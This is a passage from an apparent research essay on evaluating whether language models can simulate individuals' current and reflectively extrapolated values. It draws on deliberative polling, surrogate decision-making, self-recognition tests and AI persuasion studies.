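If the model knew each person's own preference, the correlation would be 0.70. GPT-5.4's correlation was most of the way to 0.42. A dossier on the respondent could add the difference between 0.42 and 0.70, but it did not meaningfully improve the model's predictions, whether it gave only age, gender, marital status and number of children or also included eight answers about attitudes to work, money, risk and long life. Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study cannot reveal the preferences of particular individuals.

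### Moral judgments that divide people

Generic answers should do worst where people disagree most. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) tests this on eight members of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of the eight had left at least 1,782 verdicts. GPT-4o predicted whether a member would judge a new situation acceptable or unacceptable, based on a handful of their earlier comments. The paper's system, SOLAR, chooses these comments by identifying which values conflict in the new situation and then finding comments in which the same member weighed similar values against each other. The verdicts record only what members thought when they wrote them, so the test doesn't measure how well the system predicts what they would think after longer reflection.

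The scores below are macro F1, the average of separate scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A model that called everything acceptable would score about 40. Controversial situations are those in which fewer than 70 per cent of commenters agreed.

| Comments in the prompt | All situations | Controversial situations | Two lenient members, all situations |
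|---|---|---|---|
| Other members', chosen at random | 72.2 | 52.7 | 64.5 |
| The member's own, chosen at random | 75.0 | 55.4 | 73.3 |
| The member's own, from similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 | 72.9 |
| The member's own, from similar value conflicts | 78.1 | 60.6 | 73.1 |

The first two rows are a rough person swap, and using the right person's comments raises the score by less than 3 points. Lee and Goldwasser were surprised at how well the model did with comments from the wrong people. They suggest that when the examples don't help, the model makes its own judgment of the situation, which resembles the member's because most people agree about most situations. The controversial cases support this explanation, because there the score with strangers' comments falls by almost 20 points, to a level where the model can barely distinguish one verdict from the other.

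On those cases, the member's comments about similar value conflicts helped most, raising the score 5 points above the score with randomly chosen comments by the same member. This is some evidence that a model can use information about how a person weighs values. The evidence would be stronger if Lee and Goldwasser had also tried other members' comments about the same conflicts, since relevant examples might help no matter who wrote them.

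The last column shows an easier way for a model to succeed. Two members called behaviour unacceptable in fewer than 8 per cent of cases. Giving the model a few of their own comments, on any subject, raised the score by almost 9 points, and choosing more relevant comments raised it no further. The model probably inferred that these two rarely condemn anyone, which is true and useful but is little help in predicting how they would settle a hard case. A model could similarly learn that Ben is strict without learning what he is strict about.

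### When a mistake looks like wisdom

Knowing more and reasoning better than the person represented is an error in a simulation, but it could count in the simulation's favour when the question is about reflection. Peng and colleagues found this error in their simulated people. The simulations answered questions with a correct answer almost perfectly, unlike the real participants, even though the dossiers included the participants' scores on cognitive tests. Adding an inferior option to a choice also tends to change what people pick, but it did not affect the simulations in the same way.

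Seeing an irrelevant number usually shifts people's estimates of an unknown quantity towards it. But Zhang and Ma report that when simulated people based on three of the models were asked how many countries there are in Africa, they gave the correct figure, 54, between 93 and almost 100 per cent of the time. They also report that simulations from five models refused a risky vaccine in a hypothetical scenario between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time, whereas roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse it.

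This excess rationality varies between models. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects that Zhang and Ma tested, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7. How well known an experiment is also matters. Peng and colleagues' simulations ignored a preselected option in a new experiment but followed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the model's training data included its result. Models also make errors that people don't. In the life-story study, the order of the two stories influenced GPT-5.4's immediate choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

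All these studies compared models' answers with what people think or do now, so each departure counts as an error. Suppose a tester instead asks the model what Ana would conclude with full information and clear reasoning. Under theories of idealized values, the answer should get the facts right, ignore irrelevant numbers and avoid familiar biases. The tester would probably take such an answer as a sign that the model had thought Ana's values through, even though the model gives similar answers when nobody has asked it to improve on anyone's views. The answer's good sense is therefore no evidence that the model started from her values.

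Carla's case shows how a tester can catch this. Her support for the bill rose from 2 to 7 once she learned what it covered. A model that can't represent her mistake might put her present support at 6 and her corrected support at 7. It would get a perfect score if the tester checked only the second figure, but the error in the first shows that the model started from the view of a well-informed person in Carla's position instead of Carla's own. Before asking for an extrapolated judgment, a tester should therefore check whether the model can reproduce the person's present errors, for example by having it predict the person's answers to a factual quiz.

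Some differences between simulations and the people they represent go beyond facts and logic. Peng and colleagues' simulations were more trusting of others than the people were, more willing to pay taxes for health care, more comfortable with hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. They were also less accurate on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, apparently because they tended to give that answer. If a simulated Ana is more generous, trusting and relaxed than the real one, no fact or argument has changed her views, though she may seem wiser. In Park and colleagues' games, the simulations differed from people in the opposite direction, because "rational" there means earning as much as possible. But a participant who gives a stranger half the money hasn't made a mistake that reflection would need to correct.

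The vaccine scenario is harder. Psychologists call the tendency to refuse *omission bias* because people treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. Whether that is always a bias is a moral question. Ben thinks a doctor may stop a treatment when the patient asks but may never help the patient to die, and his position depends on a distinction of this kind. After a year of study, he might give up the distinction or defend it better. A model that treats it as a reasoning error will remove it from his views straight away, and the result will read like a more consistent Ben who now accepts a narrow assisted dying law with safeguards.

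Peng and colleagues suggest that simulations like theirs may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. Ben might well want such an adviser, but they add that its values would come partly from the underlying model. He could therefore learn from it what a knowledgeable person with broadly moderate opinions thinks about his residents, but he would still have to work out his own view.

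## Comparing with what people conclude after reflection

When a model predicts that Ben would accept a narrow assisted dying law after reflection, the tester can't check this against his present views, because reflection might change them. The closest available substitute for his reflective view is the view he holds after spending some time learning about the question and discussing it.

### Predicting before the person deliberates

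In the strongest available design, the tester first records each person's view of a particular bill and collects their dossier. The model then predicts what each person will think after a set programme of reading and discussion. Before the programme starts, the tester saves the predictions, the prompt and the model version. The tester doesn't show participants the predictions, because seeing them might shift their views towards what was predicted. After the programme, everyone answers the original question again, and the tester scores the predictions against the new answers.

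The prompt should describe the real programme that Ana attends. Her view after a weekend of discussion may be partly due to a dull expert or a charming neighbour. A good forecast would account for such influences, but a judgment about what she would conclude after ideal reflection should exclude them. The tester can ask the model for both, but Ana's later view is a fair reference answer only for the forecast.

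A low error may just mean that people barely changed their views. The tester should therefore compare the model's error with the errors of two simple predictions, one that nobody changes and one that everyone moves by the average amount. That average should come from other participants, or the second prediction has an unfair advantage. The table uses invented scores for support on a scale from 0 to 10.

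| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dina | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View before | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| View after | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 | – |
| Prediction: no change | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Prediction: everyone moves by the average (+1) | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Prediction: everyone ends at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Prediction: model that uses the dossiers | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |

"No change" beats the average movement here because three of the four people hardly moved. With squared errors, the average movement does better (5.5 against 6.5) because Carla's large change counts for much more. The tester should choose the measure in advance and require the model to beat both predictions.

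A person swap with the later views can also mislead. The "no change" prediction fits people's own later views 2.5 points better than it fits other people's, although it contains no information about the effects of reflection. The difference arises because Ana's views were already far from the others' at the start.

Carla and Dina make a better comparison because they start from the same score. The model predicts 6 for Carla and 2 for Dina, with an average error of 1. If the tester swaps the two predictions, the average error rises to 5, so the swap contrast is 4. All three simple predictions have a contrast of zero because they give the same prediction for people with the same starting score. To do better, a model has to distinguish Carla's opposition, which rests on a mistake about the bill, from Dina's, which doesn't.

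Comparing people with equal starting scores also helps when answers are unreliable. Someone who carelessly circles 10 will probably circle a lower number next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Because of it, a model that moves everyone towards the middle can correctly predict some changes that have nothing to do with reflection. A control group that answers twice without deliberating shows how much of this movement to expect.

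### Deliberative Polling

The best-known source of before-and-after data is Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its goal as revealing what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Organizers survey the sample and give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in moderated small groups, attend sessions with competing experts, and answer the same survey again.

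One such event, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered voters in 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) uses its data on participants' views of the opposing party, such as whether "those people" think clearly. Hostility fell by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a 2017 poll in South Korea, participants considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026).

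Changes in the average can be larger than these. *DeliberationBench* cites research by Fishkin and colleagues in which substantial changes were not uncommon and participants learned measurable amounts about the issue. But the change in an average doesn't show how much individuals typically changed. If a tenth of the Korean panel had switched in each direction during the final session, the overall share would have stayed the same. The useful figure for a test of extrapolated judgments is the average size of the difference between each person's two answers, regardless of direction, because that is the error of the "no change" prediction. Nobody outside the Korean committee can calculate it for that poll, because the committee released individual answers only from the first survey.

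Critics question whether such changes come from reflection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, partly because members hear more arguments on that side and partly because they want each other's approval. Defenders of Deliberative Polling reply that moderators and balanced materials counteract the imbalance in arguments. They add that the desire for approval has a weaker effect because participants give their final answers privately and don't have to reach agreement.

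The Korean figures give the defenders some support, since the panel's average moved after people received information and hardly moved during the discussion. But people could have shifted in opposite directions during the discussion, leaving the average almost unchanged. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) relates what people said in small groups at three online events to how each group's opinions shifted, allowing for the opinions they started with. This can identify the kinds of discussion that accompany change, but it is harder to show that the discussion caused the change, because people who were ready to change their minds may also have talked differently.

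Even clear evidence that people move towards their neighbours' views wouldn't show whether social pressure or new arguments had moved them. A neighbour who disagrees with Ben puts pressure on him, but may also give him arguments he hasn't heard, and on most accounts, good reflection includes hearing them. To tell the two effects apart, organizers could assign people to groups at random and give some participants the same arguments in writing, without telling them who in the room believes what. If Ben changes his view only when he has to face the people who disagree with him, his later view is a poor guide to what he would conclude on reflection.

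### Simulated panels

Jang and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the Korean poll. With each of six models, they simulated 498 citizens using real records of age, sex, province, occupation and party from the first survey. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then held three rounds of debate in groups of six.

| Share in favour of resuming construction (%) | Before information | After information | After discussion |
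|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Simulated panels, lowest to highest | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |

A forecaster who repeated the panel's first result would have missed the final one by 2.2 points. The six models missed it by between 10 and 29 points. When Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen what the real respondent had originally answered, the errors fell to between 5 and 16 points, but most of the improvement came from simulated citizens taking the side they were given. All six models correctly stated the real outcome when asked about it directly, so a lack of information about the result doesn't explain the failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since five facts are very little information about a person and the summaries were a poor substitute for three days with experts.

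Further experiments by Jang and colleagues are more worrying for anyone who hopes to get a reflective view by simulating a discussion. They had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol simulate groups debating seven Korean policy questions. The groups began entirely on one side, entirely on the other, or evenly split. On six of the questions, all three kinds of group ended up close together, as one would expect if the discussion were pulling everyone towards a default answer.

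Little of the movement depended on discussion, either. When each simulated citizen could see only its own earlier statements, the groups in five of the six models ended up nearly where they had with discussion. But adding one line that restated a citizen's starting position greatly reduced the number who changed sides. Whether a simulated Ana changes her mind may therefore depend on whether the prompt restates her original view. A tester should run the simulation with and without that line before treating either result as her extrapolated judgment.

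Wali and Tayyab used a simpler procedure with the data from America in One Room. They gave five models 13 demographic facts about each participant, then asked the models the survey questions with and without the event's briefing materials. The table shows the average change on the items about the opposing party, where a positive number means more hostility. The last column is calculated from their results.

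| | Average change | Distance from the human change |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | – |
| No change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Predicting that people's views would not change was more accurate than any of the five models, although DeepSeek V3 came close because it predicted little change. Wali and Tayyab attribute the models' errors to stereotypes of partisans that override the briefing. The models only read the briefing, whereas the people also talked to one another, which may explain part of the difference.

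Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among people who had discussed politics with their opponents. They conclude that the political content makes GPT-5.1 more hostile. The result also shows that a model can appear to become more thoughtful after reading irrelevant text. A test of an extrapolated judgment should therefore include an irrelevant briefing of the same length, for the same reason that a factual-correction test includes an irrelevant fact.

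### Predicting which individuals will change

Scoring an AI's predictions for individuals requires answers from the same people before and after reflection. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* reports such answers from 391 people in Britain, who gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models received each person's first answer and the same comments. Their average error in predicting the second answer ranged from 0.64 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.90 points (Llama 3.3 70B) on a five-point scale.

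Those errors mean little until we know how far people moved, because that distance is the error we would get by predicting no change for everyone. That baseline is likely to be hard to beat, because people kept their original view more often than the models predicted. When people did change, they tended to move further than predicted. A model that predicts a small shift for everyone is therefore wrong about the many people who don't move and the few who are persuaded.

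The models also ranked the three comments by how convincing each person would find them. Their rankings were almost unrelated to the people's own, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. So even a prediction close to someone's later view may not reflect what persuaded that person. A model that can't identify which arguments persuade Ana has little basis for extrapolating what she would conclude after a year of hearing arguments.

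In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected more data on discussion itself. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics, among them whether euthanasia can be justified. Everyone privately recorded an opinion on a six-point scale, chatted online for four minutes with each of the other three members, and then privately recorded their opinion again. Language models simulated the same discussions, starting from each participant's demographics, initial opinion and reasons.

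One of their measures is the error in predicting how much each person changed. If *x* is a person's first opinion, *h* the person's last and *m* the simulated last opinion, the error is

|(*m* − *x*) − (*h* − *x*)| = |*m* − *h*|.

When the simulation starts from the person's real opinion, the error in the predicted change is therefore the same as the error in the predicted final view. Scoring the change is no harder a test than scoring the final view, so the model's error still has to be compared with |*h* − *x*|, the error from predicting no change.

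Chuang and colleagues include simple reference predictions and a fitted DeGroot model, a formula that moves each person's numerical opinion towards those of the people they talk to, regardless of what anyone says. They report that the formula predicted well how much groups converged, though on average it overestimated the convergence of publicly stated opinions. If a language model predicts no better than such a formula, reading the conversation has given it no advantage.

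The standard deviation of private opinions within human groups fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.34 in groups simulated by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. People did move towards their partners' opinions, but the model overstated this shift. Training it on other groups' discussions reduced the fall to 0.06 and improved its predictions of individual changes, though clear errors remained. Training can therefore correct at least some of the excessive agreement.

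Both studies concern brief encounters, as does the ChangeMyView experiment, in which a single reply changed someone's mind. Applying their results to reflective views assumes that what changes people's minds in half an hour also determines what they conclude after long study. A person may resist a good argument during a short chat and accept it weeks later.

### Standing in for one member of a group

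If a model could predict how someone would respond in a discussion, it might take part on that person's behalf. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models for a limited version of this task. In their data, three to five people in Britain each write an opinion on a political question, and a mediator (a language model) drafts a statement the group might agree on. Each person then critiques the draft, and the mediator revises it. The trained model, or *digital representative*, writes only the critique, using the question, the draft and the person's written opinion.

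Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative doesn't need to reproduce a person's exact words, since many differences in wording have no effect on the group's decision. They define a good representative as one that leaves the expected outcome equally good for the participants. In simplified form, the quantity to keep small is

max over *τ* and *Q* of |*E*[*Q*(outcome with the person)] − *E*[*Q*(outcome with the representative)]|,

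where *τ* is a procedure for turning contributions into an outcome, and *Q* scores how much participants would like that outcome. In the experiment, *τ* was the mediator and *Q* was another model's estimate of how far each participant would agree with the revised statement.

They tested the system on 462 people whose data they had kept out of training. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained representatives replaced either one person's critique or everyone's. Untrained models did significantly worse. This is reasonable evidence that trained models can help researchers simulate the outcome of such a procedure.

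The measure is much weaker evidence about any one participant. Jarrett and colleagues found that the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one often changes little, whatever the replacement says. Suppose Ben is the only one of five people to object to a draft in favour of assisted dying, and the mediator disregards his critique. A representative that writes "I agree with this" in his place would leave the revised statement unchanged and earn a perfect score, even though it reversed his view. The measure is therefore least informative about people in the minority, whom substitution is also most likely to misrepresent.

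The definition could deal with this because it takes the worst result over a range of procedures. Using a single mediator hides Ben's false agreement, but it would show up at once if the tester added a procedure that picks one critique at random and rewrites the statement to satisfy it.

The experiment also doesn't test what people conclude after reflection. The representative starts from an opinion the person has just written and predicts their immediate reaction to a draft. Nobody recorded whether the participants later changed their minds or asked them whether the representative had spoken for them. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the best evidence of representation would be endorsement by the people represented.

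### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Long before language models existed, doctors and families had to make decisions for patients who couldn't make their own. Under the *substituted-judgment standard*, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers typically describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still answer and ask whether the patient would want a certain treatment. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer.

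Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 such studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* and found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. This figure should be compared with a baseline, as a model's score should, because always predicting the most common choice might be just as accurate.

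Surrogates also put their own wishes in place of the patient's. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001) asked surrogates to predict a close relative's choices and to say what they would want for themselves. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the relatives' actual ones. This is the human counterpart of substitution, and it occurs even among people who have known the patient for decades. Because families often share values, it sometimes produces correct answers, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the surrogate was thinking of the patient.

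Some bioethicists hope a model could do better. A *personalized patient preference predictor* would learn from a patient's own writing and records to estimate which treatment the patient would choose. Giubilini and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that idea, described it in 2024 as a proposal, unlike a personalized writing tool that researchers had already piloted. To show that the predictor works, a tester would need to compare it with the patient's surrogate, with the most common choice, and with the same system given another patient's records.

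Such a comparison would still have the same weakness as the surrogate studies, where the reference answer is usually a choice the patient made earlier about an imagined situation. Someone who feels well may say that life on a ventilator would be unbearable, but think differently when the alternative is death. Giubilini and colleagues argue that people's values are fairly stable in the short or medium term but shift over longer periods as their circumstances and choices change. A predictor could therefore match a patient's old answer perfectly and still misrepresent what the patient wants when the decision has to be made.

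The before-and-after design could let these tests compare predictions with more reflective views. Researchers would ask patients whether they would want a ventilator, record the model's and the surrogate's predictions, and then let the patients see what the treatment involves and talk to people who have been through it. The patients' answers a month later would be a better reference than their first reactions, though they would still concern an imagined situation.

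### One week is one path

A later view shows only where one person ended up on one occasion. Different good procedures may lead Ana to different views, so her answer after a week with one group and one set of books can't show where the others would lead. She also can't start the week over, because she would bring what she learned the first time.

With many participants, a tester can at least estimate how much the path matters. Suppose the tester randomly assigns people with similar starting views to groups, and some groups hear the disabled speakers first while others hear the dying patients first. If later views differ between groups by more than chance would produce, some of each person's change came from the path. No one could have predicted that part from a dossier compiled beforehand, so the tester shouldn't penalize a model for missing it. The tester can also ask everyone again six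 months later to see which changes lasted.

Those later answers might reverse our judgment of the model. For example, Ana's support might fall from 8 to 6 on the last day, after a disabled speaker describes how often strangers assume his life isn't worth living. Over the following months, she might read more, decide that the bill's safeguards address his concern, and return to 8. A saved prediction of 8 would have been wrong by 2 points at the end of the week and right half a year later, and it could be wrong again after another year.

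## Asking people to recognize or endorse their own extrapolation

Finding out what Ana concludes takes months, so a tester may prefer to show her the model's extrapolation now and ask whether it sounds right. Her answer is weak evidence either way. She might reject a correct extrapolation because it lies at what Yudkowsky called medium distance, meaning that she would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious to her. Her approval may be even weaker evidence, because people readily approve of descriptions that weren't based on them.

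### What approval is worth

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people can accept a generic description as an accurate account of themselves. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their interests, and a week later handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. One statement was that the reader was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics at about 4.3 on average.

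An extrapolated judgment can work the same way. "You would come to see that both compassion and protection matter" fits Ana, Ben and nearly everyone else. People are less likely to accept a definite verdict on a particular bill by accident, but they sometimes accept definite statements that contradict what they have just said.

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly switch people's choices and test whether they notice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and some justified their choice with features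 that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They had 160 people mark their agreement with 12 statements on a paper form. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements and left the marks in place. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. So if a tester tells Ben that he would accept a narrow assisted dying law and asks why this suits him, a good explanation from Ben proves little. He does have the advantage of knowing that a model wrote his answer, whereas those participants believed the answers were their own.

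### Choosing one text out of four

A person's approval is more informative when they can compare several extrapolations. Suppose the tester shows Dina, who opposes the bill, four unlabelled extrapolations and asks which is hers. The model wrote one from her dossier and the other three from other people's.

The three decoys should match Dina's extrapolation in style and, as in a careful person swap, in topic. They should also come from people who share her present conclusion. If Ana's extrapolation were among them, Dina could rule it out because it starts from support for the bill, without learning anything about where her own reasons lead. Ben's and Carla's extrapolations would make better decoys, since both people oppose the bill for different reasons.

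Someone who guesses among *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*. With four options and 40 people, guessing produces 10 correct choices on average. The chance of 15 or more is about 5.4 per cent and the chance of 16 or more is about 2.6 per cent, so at least 16 people must choose correctly for the result to pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

Suppose 22 of the 40 choose correctly. That doesn't mean that 22 people recognized themselves, because some were lucky. If a share *s* recognize their own text and everyone else guesses, the expected number of correct choices is

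40 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) / 4].

Setting this to 22 gives *s* = 0.4. On that assumption, 16 people recognized their text, and 6 of the other 24 guessed right.

This design also protects against flattery. Suppose the tester puts people in groups of four and shows each group its members' four texts. If all four people claim the same text because it sounds wise and balanced, exactly one of them is right, which is the chance rate. A text's general appeal can't raise the overall score, because it attracts three wrong people for every right one. If the tester had only asked people whether they approved of the text, it would have scored 100 per cent.

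A low score is harder to interpret. If the four people's values really would converge, accurate extrapolations would be too similar for any of them to pick out their own. The tester should therefore have independent readers check how much the texts differ in substance.

One of the decoys can be the model default, a text written for no one in particular. Suppose 16 of 40 people choose their own text, 16 choose the default, and 4 choose each of the two texts written for strangers. As a group, they prefer their own text to the strangers' texts but not to the default. The tester would expect this result from substitution, but people may also choose the default because, as Forer found, they tend to accept general descriptions as accurate descriptions of themselves.

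### When the biography gives it away

Ana's extrapolation mentions her father's illness. If no other text in her set does, she will recognize hers from that biographical detail, even if the model has given her the wrong verdict for the wrong reasons. The tester then learns nothing about her values from her choice.

The tester should therefore remove names, jobs, relatives, places and distinctive phrases, and have every text rewritten in the same plain style. To check this, the tester can give strangers a short biography of Ana that leaves out her opinions and ask them to pick out her text. If they succeed more often than chance, some clues remain.

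Removing details can also remove reasons, such as Ben's concern for his residents. The tester can keep the reason in general terms ("people who depend on others already feel pressure not to cost too much"), but it may lose some of its force for Ben. The tester can instead put the same biography into every option. All four of Ana's texts would then mention her father, but only one would follow the reasoning that the model derived from her dossier, so she would have to choose by the argument.

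Even then, Ana might pick the text closest to what she already believes. If she recognizes her own extrapolation, the model has kept something that distinguishes her from others who currently share her conclusion, but that doesn't show she would reach the conclusion in the text.

### People judging a model's account of them

No study described here used this full design, but *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) came close to part of it. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion over several weeks, sending an average of about 159 messages each, and filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In a later interview, they saw four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated every answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Two of the questions, one on wealth and one on community versus individual freedom, were the same for everyone,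 and each participant had written the other three.

| What the model wrote the answer from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People clearly preferred answers based on their own material. But the decoys were synthetic people with random or opposite values, not other participants, which makes the task much easier than choosing among four real people's texts. Several participants found the opposite persona obvious, and random values can produce a combination that hardly anyone holds. The participants were also young people recruited through the researchers' own networks, so an answer written for a typical member of the group might have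 scored nearly as well as the personal one. Showing each participant another participant's answer would have settled this.

Opposites are a common choice of decoy. Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, asked 23 pupils to choose between two unlabelled profiles, one of their learning preferences and one of the opposite. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, but if most pupils have similar preferences, a system that gave them all the same profile would do much better than that.

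In Yun and colleagues' study, a high rating for one answer did not necessarily rule out another. One participant gave 6 out of 6 both to the answer based on his chats and to its supposed opposite, explaining that the two didn't contradict each other. A rating of "like me" could also refer to either the opinion or how it was phrased. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this, and participants commented on style more than on anything else.

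In the interview, participants also compared charts of their own values without knowing how each was made. Of the 20, 15 preferred the chart based on their questionnaire answers, and 5 preferred the one the model had inferred from their chats. Some of the five had misread questions or habitually chosen middling answers, so the questionnaire answers were an imperfect reference.

One participant's reaction suggests that showing people explanations can lead them to accept a model's mistakes. He had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 for importance, but the model rated it 2 because the subject never came up in his chats. When he read this reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had wrongly treated his silence on the subject as a lack of concern, and its fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer. A tester who asked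 for his approval at that moment would have counted the model's error as a success.

All of this concerns the values people hold now. Applying it to the views they would hold after reflection assumes that someone who can recognize a description of their present self can also recognize a description of a self they haven't yet become.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people to endorse a step of reflection. They tried Moral Graph Elicitation, a method intended to work out what values should guide an AI system, on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three situations, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when replying, and condensed their answers into a short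 "values card".

Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who move from one value to another. In one, somebody who wanted to instil discipline in a child comes to think that curiosity is a better route to the same sense of achievement. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

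This comes closer to extrapolation than asking about present opinions does, since each arrow records a change that people regard as moral learning. But participants judge a fictional person's change, and the result describes a population without predicting what any particular participant would conclude.

The study reports two approval figures of about 89 per cent, but neither measures the accuracy of an extrapolation. First, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. Second, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the second figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think a vote placed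 their value fairly and still prefer it to the one voted wiser.

When a new card closely matched an existing one, their system showed the participant the existing card, which it had written after interviewing somebody else. Later, 95 per cent of participants said that the merged card represented them well, another figure that resembles Forer's. The matching may have been very good, or the cards may have been general enough to suit many people. Showing some participants a randomly chosen card would help to distinguish these explanations.

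A published transcript shows how approval can hide a reservation. A participant who considered abortion murder received a card saying that the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own faith. The interviewer narrowed the question until it covered only the participant's own conversations with the chatbot, got the answer "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and accepted the card, although its wording still covered every religion.

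The stories are a further problem because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how much a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to give half the participants a reverse story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also think this person became wiser, the votes are a result of how the stories are told.

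### When reading the extrapolation changes the reader

An extrapolation can also persuade the person who reads it. If Ana reads that she would come to favour stricter safeguards, and why, she may start to favour them because of what she read, and the tester would then record an accurate prediction.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues asked 130 people in Japan about two dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants gave their judgment, then read aloud a ChatGPT argument for the other side. After reading it, 32 per cent reversed their judgment about pulling a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and 37 per cent reversed their judgment about pushing a man off a footbridge. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI didn't predict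 who would.

The experiment had no group that read a human's argument and no group that answered twice without reading an argument, so some of the reversals may be ordinary wavering. A move from 3 to 4 on the six-point scale counted as a reversal. Still, ChatGPT's arguments moved people in both directions, so a reader's agreement with one of them can't show that it describes the view the reader was already moving toward.

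Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, also looked at whether changes last. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from *deontological* principles, according to which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarian principles, according to which the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The researchers scored each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

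The two groups started out alike. Afterwards, each group scored higher than the other on its own chatbot's principle. The table shows these differences in standard deviations.

| Gap between the groups | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.98 | 0.73 |

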